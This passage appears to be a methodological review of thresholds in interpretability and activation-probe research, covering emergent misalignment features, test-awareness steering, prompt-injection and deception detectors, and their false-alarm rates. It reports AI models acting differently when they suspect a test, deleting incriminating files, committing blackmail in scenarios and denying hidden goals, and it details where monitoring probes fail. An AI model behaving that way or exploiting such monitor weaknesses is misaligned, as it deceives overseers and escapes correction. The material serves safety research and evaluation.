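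Wang and colleagues suggest that features like the toxic persona feature could give an early warning of misalignment, and this conclusion does depend on what counts as a large rise. When 5% of the training examples were wrong, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were wrong for health advice, and 75% for code. To support using the feature as a warning, one would have to compare the rise at 5% with the differences between repeated training runs on entirely correct data.

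The follow-up study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, builds a control into its measurement, so that changes that come merely from fine-tuning on a subject cancel out and those specific to the misaligned training remain. For each subject, the researchers then took the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, and chose among them by reading their descriptions. They prioritized features related to topics such as jailbreaks, deception, toxic content and mockery, and features that appeared for several subjects.

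The cancellation is good practice, but the researchers chose the final list by hand. It contains features for deception and mockery partly because they were looking for such features, so the list can't be evidence that misalignment works through them. Steering can still show what each feature does.

Cut-offs from one setting may also fail in another. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed directions for traits such as assertiveness while the model played different characters, and the directions changed with the character. A threshold derived from a model's default character may be least reliable when the model has adopted a different one, which is the situation safety researchers worry about.

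### Test awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic compared an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final one to find features related to test awareness. For each of several datasets, it listed the ten features whose activity had risen most. It then focused on four of them, labelled fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. These four features made up 10 of the 40 entries on the lists for the four datasets that tempt the model to misbehave.

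Many of the other features on the lists were for things like colons in data files, fragments of words and business emails. A feature for sexual role play ranked first on the financial crimes dataset and appeared in three of the four lists, more than two of the four chosen features did. Ranking alone would not have singled out test awareness. People chose the four features because their descriptions suggested an explanation, which still needed to be tested.

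Anthropic also looked at text unrelated to misconduct. Feature activity barely changed on ordinary documents but changed a lot on random chat prompts, where the features mostly concerned conversation layout. A large change on the misconduct datasets would therefore not have been remarkable by itself.

Anthropic tested whether the shift mattered by steering the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features (the original four and six more), and each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two prompts. In 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, the unsteered model never did, and more than 80% of the time it said that it was being tested. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made it say so less often. Steering against some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios.

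As a control, the researchers did the same with ten random SAE features of the same length. These reduced mentions of testing less and caused no misaligned actions. SAE features are a stricter control than isotropic directions. The result makes it unlikely that just any change of that size would have caused the misconduct.

If misconduct were equally likely with and without a vector, the probability that all eight changed scenarios would shift towards misconduct would be (1/2)⁸, or 0.004. Multiplying by 14 to correct for the number of vectors gives a rough estimate of 0.05. The largest effect is probably real, but a vector that changed only one or two scenarios may have done so by chance.

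The choice of steering strength adds some uncertainty because Anthropic tuned it ad hoc, looking for the most visible effects that didn't garble the text. Anthropic says that the field needs more systematic methods. The random features had the same length as the chosen ones, but the comparison would have been stricter if Anthropic had also searched for the best strength for each random feature.

Random features also can't show what else a vector contains. Each of the four prompt differences came from a single pair of prompts, so it includes any effects of their particular wording. In one pair, both prompts had a greeting but only the first had a sentence about testing before it, so their difference includes the effect of adding any sentence at all.

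In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first. Anthropic notes that the steering may simply have made it reason less well. To see whether the features matter without steering, the researchers checked whether the four features predicted misconduct in 1,000 responses from the early version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misconduct weakly but better than chance, and even more weakly when the researchers counted only the prompt's tokens. According to the system card, the features explain a small part of the variation.

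Another method in the card avoids choosing features altogether. It exaggerates the differences between two models' output scores:

amplified logits = new model's logits + α × (new model's logits − old model's logits)

When Anthropic used this method to exaggerate how Claude Sonnet 4.5 differs from Claude Sonnet 4, the model more often mentioned being tested, and did so earlier. This result supports the claim that awareness of tests had grown, but it doesn't identify the features responsible.

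### Later steering experiments and their controls

Anthropic has repeated the steering with later models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes that model's system card, which reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. Under the second explanation, suppressing the vector removes a useful skill, and the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

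*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. That comparison helps judge whether a new model is at least as safe as its predecessors, but showing whether the steering worked by reducing test awareness requires a comparison with other vectors in the same model.

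Such a comparison can turn out differently than it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. gentic.news describes a replication with GLM-5, an open-weight model, on a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Vectors unrelated to testing reportedly changed the blackmail rate as much as the test-awareness vectors did. This summary is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the original results. If it is right, researchers have to repeat the random-vector control for each model and scenario.

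In a small replication in the discussion of *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, the model's power-seeking score was 19 without steering, 24 with a random vector as a control, and 33 with the vector under study. About a third of the 14-point rise could therefore come from merely disturbing the activations, although one random vector gives only a rough idea of the range. When two components of the vector were tested separately, the "evaluator" component raised the score to 42 and the "criterion" component lowered it to 13, so giving the whole vector one name would have hidden two opposite effects.

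In most of these experiments, nobody knows how the model would behave if it truly believed it was deployed. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering did make this model act as if deployed. Because the correct behavior is known in advance, the choice of cut-off matters much less. It is still unclear whether a habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model resembles one that arises in ordinary training.

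### The same steering strength for models of different sizes

Singh and Chaudhary computed a test-awareness direction for each layer from 204 prompts. They used AUROC to measure how well each direction distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in a second dataset of 200. AUROC is the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They steered at the four layers with the highest AUROC.

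Choosing layers on a second dataset is good practice, because a direction may fit the prompts it came from too closely. But the best layer will usually score above chance even if every direction is useless. With 100 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless direction has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 32 such directions would average about 0.58 if the layers were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how high the best layer's AUROC gets by chance.

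The researchers tested their methods on 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests. Steering changed the answer on 27% of them on average. Having a language model rewrite the prompt to look less like a test changed it on 48%, and doing both changed it on 71%. These figures measure only how a model answers when asked whether a prompt is a test, so its other behaviour may not have changed.

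The main comparison doesn't include a random vector or a neutral rewrite as a control, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed anyway. Testing a rewrite that kept the prompt's test-like features would show how much of the 48% comes from removing those features.

The claim about model size also depends on the choice of steering strength. Steering changed 39% of verdicts in Gemma 3 12B and 41% in Phi-3 Medium, but only 15.5–25.5% in the four smaller models. Singh and Chaudhary suggest that smaller models represent test awareness less clearly. But they used a strength of −0.6 for every model, and if that number multiplies a direction of length one, steering makes a relatively smaller change in a model with longer activations. Choosing strengths that give the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts would help separate the two explanations.

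### Distances between clean and attacked prompts

Guo and colleagues paired attacked prompts with clean prompts for the same task, covering 40 kinds of attack and five models. For each of the 100,000 pairs, they computed the cosine distance and the relative distance between the two prompts' last-token activations in every layer. They used both measures to check whether the pattern across layers depended on the choice of distance.

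This is a sensible precaution, but agreement between these two measures is only modest evidence, because they can disagree only about pairs of activations whose lengths differ.

The models have between 25 and 49 recorded layers, so the researchers expressed depth as a fraction:

u = ℓ / (L − 1)

where ℓ is the layer, counted from 0, and L is the number of layers. Layer 12 of 25 and layer 24 of 49 are both at u = 0.5. The formula lines up the curves from different models without assuming that those layers do the same job.

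Pairing the prompts by task removes the effect of the topic, but not the effects of other changes an attack makes, such as encoding the request in a cipher or spreading it over a long conversation. Guo and colleagues deliberately count these effects as part of the shift, which makes sense for detecting whether someone has tampered with a prompt. To attribute the shift to harmful intent, one would also have to measure the shift when a harmless request is encoded in the same cipher or spread over a similarly long conversation.

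### Shifts that reveal the training data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* translates shifts in activations into words and doesn't set a minimum size for them. The researchers ran each model on 10,000 samples of general text, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated the average difference for a model trained on risky financial advice, the top word was "stocks", although the sample text had nothing to do with finance.

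A language model that knew the purpose of the fine-tuning judged how many of the top 20 words were relevant to it. The researchers reported the score from the best token position, which gave the method several chances to score well, but they scored the average activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model in the same way, so these baselines had the same chances. They left one model out of this comparison because words about programming at the first token had inflated its scores, and they reported the full results separately.

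They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations and compared the resulting text with the training data, using the model's unsteered answers and an ordinary chat dataset as baselines. An AI investigator also tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. Investigators that could see the activation results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as those that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This rule suits the claim because a shift that lets an investigator identify the training must contain information about it, whatever its size.

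The study covers 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Removing the shift made them worse at their training task and better on unrelated text, which suggests they had overfitted to the subject of their training. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, but sometimes the models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

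Safety researchers often use narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for models that acquire a bad trait during ordinary training. If narrow training produces an unusually clear shift in activations, a threshold that easily identifies these stand-ins could miss the same trait in a model with more varied training.

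## Alarm thresholds in detectors that read activations

A detector that monitors a model in use also needs a cut-off, but its operators choose one by asking how many false alarms they can afford. The detector turns a text's activations into a score, usually with a trained classifier (a probe), and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold. To set the threshold, operators score a sample of benign text, which is ordinary text without the problem in question:

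threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores

Here α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 benign texts and α = 0.01, the threshold is set so that ten of them score above it. The benign scores act as a null baseline, so an alarm means roughly that the text has p ≤ α.

The explanatory studies in the previous section test whether a shift supports a claim about the model. A detector has to classify each text, which is often harder. Suppose that deceptive answers score half a standard deviation higher than honest ones on average, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the difference is about 11 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would catch only about 3% of deceptive ones.

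### When true cases are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of true cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one text in 10,000 is a true case. A million texts then contain 100 true cases, of which 90 raise an alarm. The other 999,900 texts raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%.

Catching all 100 true cases would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1.0%. Operators would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real. The rarity of true cases therefore matters as much as the detector's quality, and tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts hide this effect.

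Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At that rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They judged the probe too weak to use alone where false alarms affect users, but useful as a first filter. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which the first stage uses little compute and can have a higher false-alarm rate because it passes flagged conversations to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them.

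If a second check in the example also caught 90% of true cases and had 1% false alarms, and its errors were independent of the first check's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would pass both checks. The share of alarms that were true would rise from 0.9% to 45%. In practice, two detectors are likely to be wrong about some of the same texts, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Four detectors and their thresholds

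*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts weighted ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms under this weighting.

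The probe the researchers selected had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on short, ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% on harmless questions about security. It caught 91% of short attack prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary, about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. The researchers also had a language model decide the cases where the probe was uncertain, which were about 8% of prompts. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

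*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates a linear probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set the probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that threshold, the probe stopped attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate is fairer than setting every threshold at 0.5, because a score of 0.5 can correspond to a different false-alarm rate for each detector.

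Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false. After each step an agent took, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In simulated tasks where some agents secretly pursued a second goal, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 (guessing would score 0.5).

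They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on the benign steps in the same test. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 1% on those steps, so it isn't evidence of what the rate would be on new transcripts. At this threshold, the best probe on each of three models caught more of the harmful steps than the strongest language-model monitor in that comparison. They also say false positives may be an obstacle to real use.

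The fourth detector measures an activation shift directly. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's activations after it read the user's request, and again after it read outside text such as a search result. If the outside text contained instructions of its own, the difference between the two activations changed in a recognisable way. A linear probe on these differences reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all six models. The paper reports AUROC instead of the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how many false alarms the detector would raise in use.

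A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages detection over all false-alarm rates, including those too high to be useful. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold with 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply about 70% detection at 1% false alarms.

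### The same threshold on different text

A false-alarm rate holds only for text like the benign sample used to set the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts, a linear probe's false-alarm rate was 12% to 26%, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

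With only 200 benign prompts, the rate could have reached about 9% by chance, but most of the results were higher. The probe was also trained on other Dolly prompts as benign examples, so it gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores. A null baseline taken from the training data or very similar text is likely to be too low.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead lowered the false-alarm rate to 3–5%, but it also lowered the average detection rate from 95% to 71% in Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% in Vicuna. Much of the original detection rate had therefore depended on a false-alarm rate far above the stated 5%.

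Longer text can cause larger failures. Kramár and colleagues set all their thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
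| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The probe that averaged scores over all tokens and the one that took the maximum had the same false-alarm rate on short prompts. On long prompts, the averaging probe missed short harmful requests because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted their scores, while the maximum probe raised more false alarms because a maximum can only rise as tokens are added. The selected probe used weighted averages over small windows, which kept both kinds of error low, so its threshold also worked well on long text. However, it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

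Checking a text in pieces raises the false-alarm rate for a similar reason. If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document divided into 402 windows, where a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require about 0.0025% per window. The true rate is probably below 98% because neighbouring windows resemble one another. Operators can avoid the problem by calibrating the threshold on the highest score of each whole document.

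Translation changes the task-drift detector's scores. Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a version that measures a distance between the two activations, and reported its mean and standard deviation for several kinds of text in the Mixtral model. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes the distances follow bell curves and uses a threshold of 0.99, which under that assumption gives 1% false alarms on the clean documents.

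| Text the model read | Distance | Share above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 0.55 ± 0.19 | 1% |
| Injected instruction in English | 1.35 ± 0.17 | 98% |
| Injected instruction in another language | 1.20 ± 0.24 | 81% |
| Harmless chat logs, marked only as a conversation | 1.15 ± 0.31 | 70% |
| Harmless chat logs, with a strong warning to ignore instructions in them | 0.54 ± 0.20 | 1% |

Harmless chat logs scored almost as high as translated injections. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't regard this simply as an error, because a model may treat the requests in a chat log as requests to itself, and the distance fell when they told the model not to. Operators who wanted to detect attacks would still have to deal with these alarms, and testing on clean encyclopaedia-style documents would not have revealed the problem.

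Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. Gao set the threshold on 100 benign cases, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. On new tasks, the probe gave false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If these cases had come from the same distribution as the first 100, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. A monitor that read only the text had a false-alarm rate of 20%, so the problem wasn't specific to activations. Another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

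A threshold's false-alarm rate can rise or fall on new text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of general text exceeded a threshold, compared with 12.7% of chat instructions and 3.8% of answers with many numbers. A lower rate can mean that the detector is less sensitive on that kind of text, so it isn't necessarily an improvement.

### How much benign text a threshold needs

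Suppose operators set the threshold at the highest of m independent benign scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m scores fell below the top fraction α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. With 19 benign texts and α = 0.05, this probability is 38%. So although 19 null values are enough for p = 0.05, they are too few to be confident that a detector's false-alarm rate will stay below 5%.

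To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most α, operators need enough benign texts, m, for (1 − α)ᵐ to be at most 0.05. That takes at least 59 texts for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A threshold at the highest benign score may miss most true cases. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent benign cases, so Gao set no threshold. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases, because a task that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger others.

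More benign text makes the estimate more precise, but not more relevant to the application. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated another detector on equally small samples of real users' prompts and Dolly prompts, and calibrating on the users' prompts gave lower false-alarm rates on new user traffic. Operators therefore need benign text from the application itself, with the usual lengths, languages and formats, and they have to recalibrate when these change.

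### What an alarm shows about the named concept

If a detector works well on new text, activations in positive cases differ consistently from those in benign cases, but the difference may come from something other than the concept the detector is named after. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that a simple classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts could score an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard test.

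The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injected text. In familiar applications, standard probes with a threshold of 0.5 flagged a median of 80% of these harmless counterparts. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack. Adding such cases to the training data and changing the training method cut these rates to 17% and 11%, respectively.

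A detector can be useful even if it responds partly to something other than what it is named for. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold at 1% false alarms on normal tool outputs, the standard probes still caught a median of 79% of successful attacks in familiar applications. Most of the harmless twins scored below this strict threshold, so the probes' reliance on position mattered less. This result might satisfy operators, but it wouldn't justify claiming that the model has a direction for injected instructions.

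Matched comparisons are a stricter test of whether a probe detects what it is named for. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes for harmful requests had an AUROC above 0.99 on a broad test but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

Deception probes have a similar weakness, because researchers often produce lies by instructing a model to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that such probes could separate honest from deceptive instructions even when the response made no claim that could be true or false. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had an AUROC of 0.94 in a smaller model and 0.98 in a larger one on a test that mixed instructed and spontaneous lies. At the threshold in use, it flagged only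 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one.

A detector may read activations from a different model than the one that acted. *AgentDecept* gave transcripts of Gemini agents to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained its probe on GLM's activations. The probe can therefore show that GLM represents something about false statements in the text it reads, but not what was happening inside Gemini.

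Hollinsworth and colleagues have stronger evidence that their probe detects more than the wording. They studied eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven from earlier research and one of their own. In one test, they compared the same denial from a model that had the goal and one that didn't. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The two models might also have differed in other ways, but a second test compared denials within each model, and the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight. The models' answers to a follow-up question about honesty did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

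In the weakest case, the AUROC was only 0.63. The researchers argue that this model didn't believe it had the hidden goal in that context, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. That explanation is plausible, but it shows why such a probe is hard to test. When the probe fails to flag a denial, either it has missed a lie or the model believes what it wrote, and we need independent evidence of the model's beliefs to tell which.

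An alarm can also go off without a change in the model's behaviour. Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances whether or not the model carried out the injected instruction. A security team may only need to know that the model has processed such an instruction.
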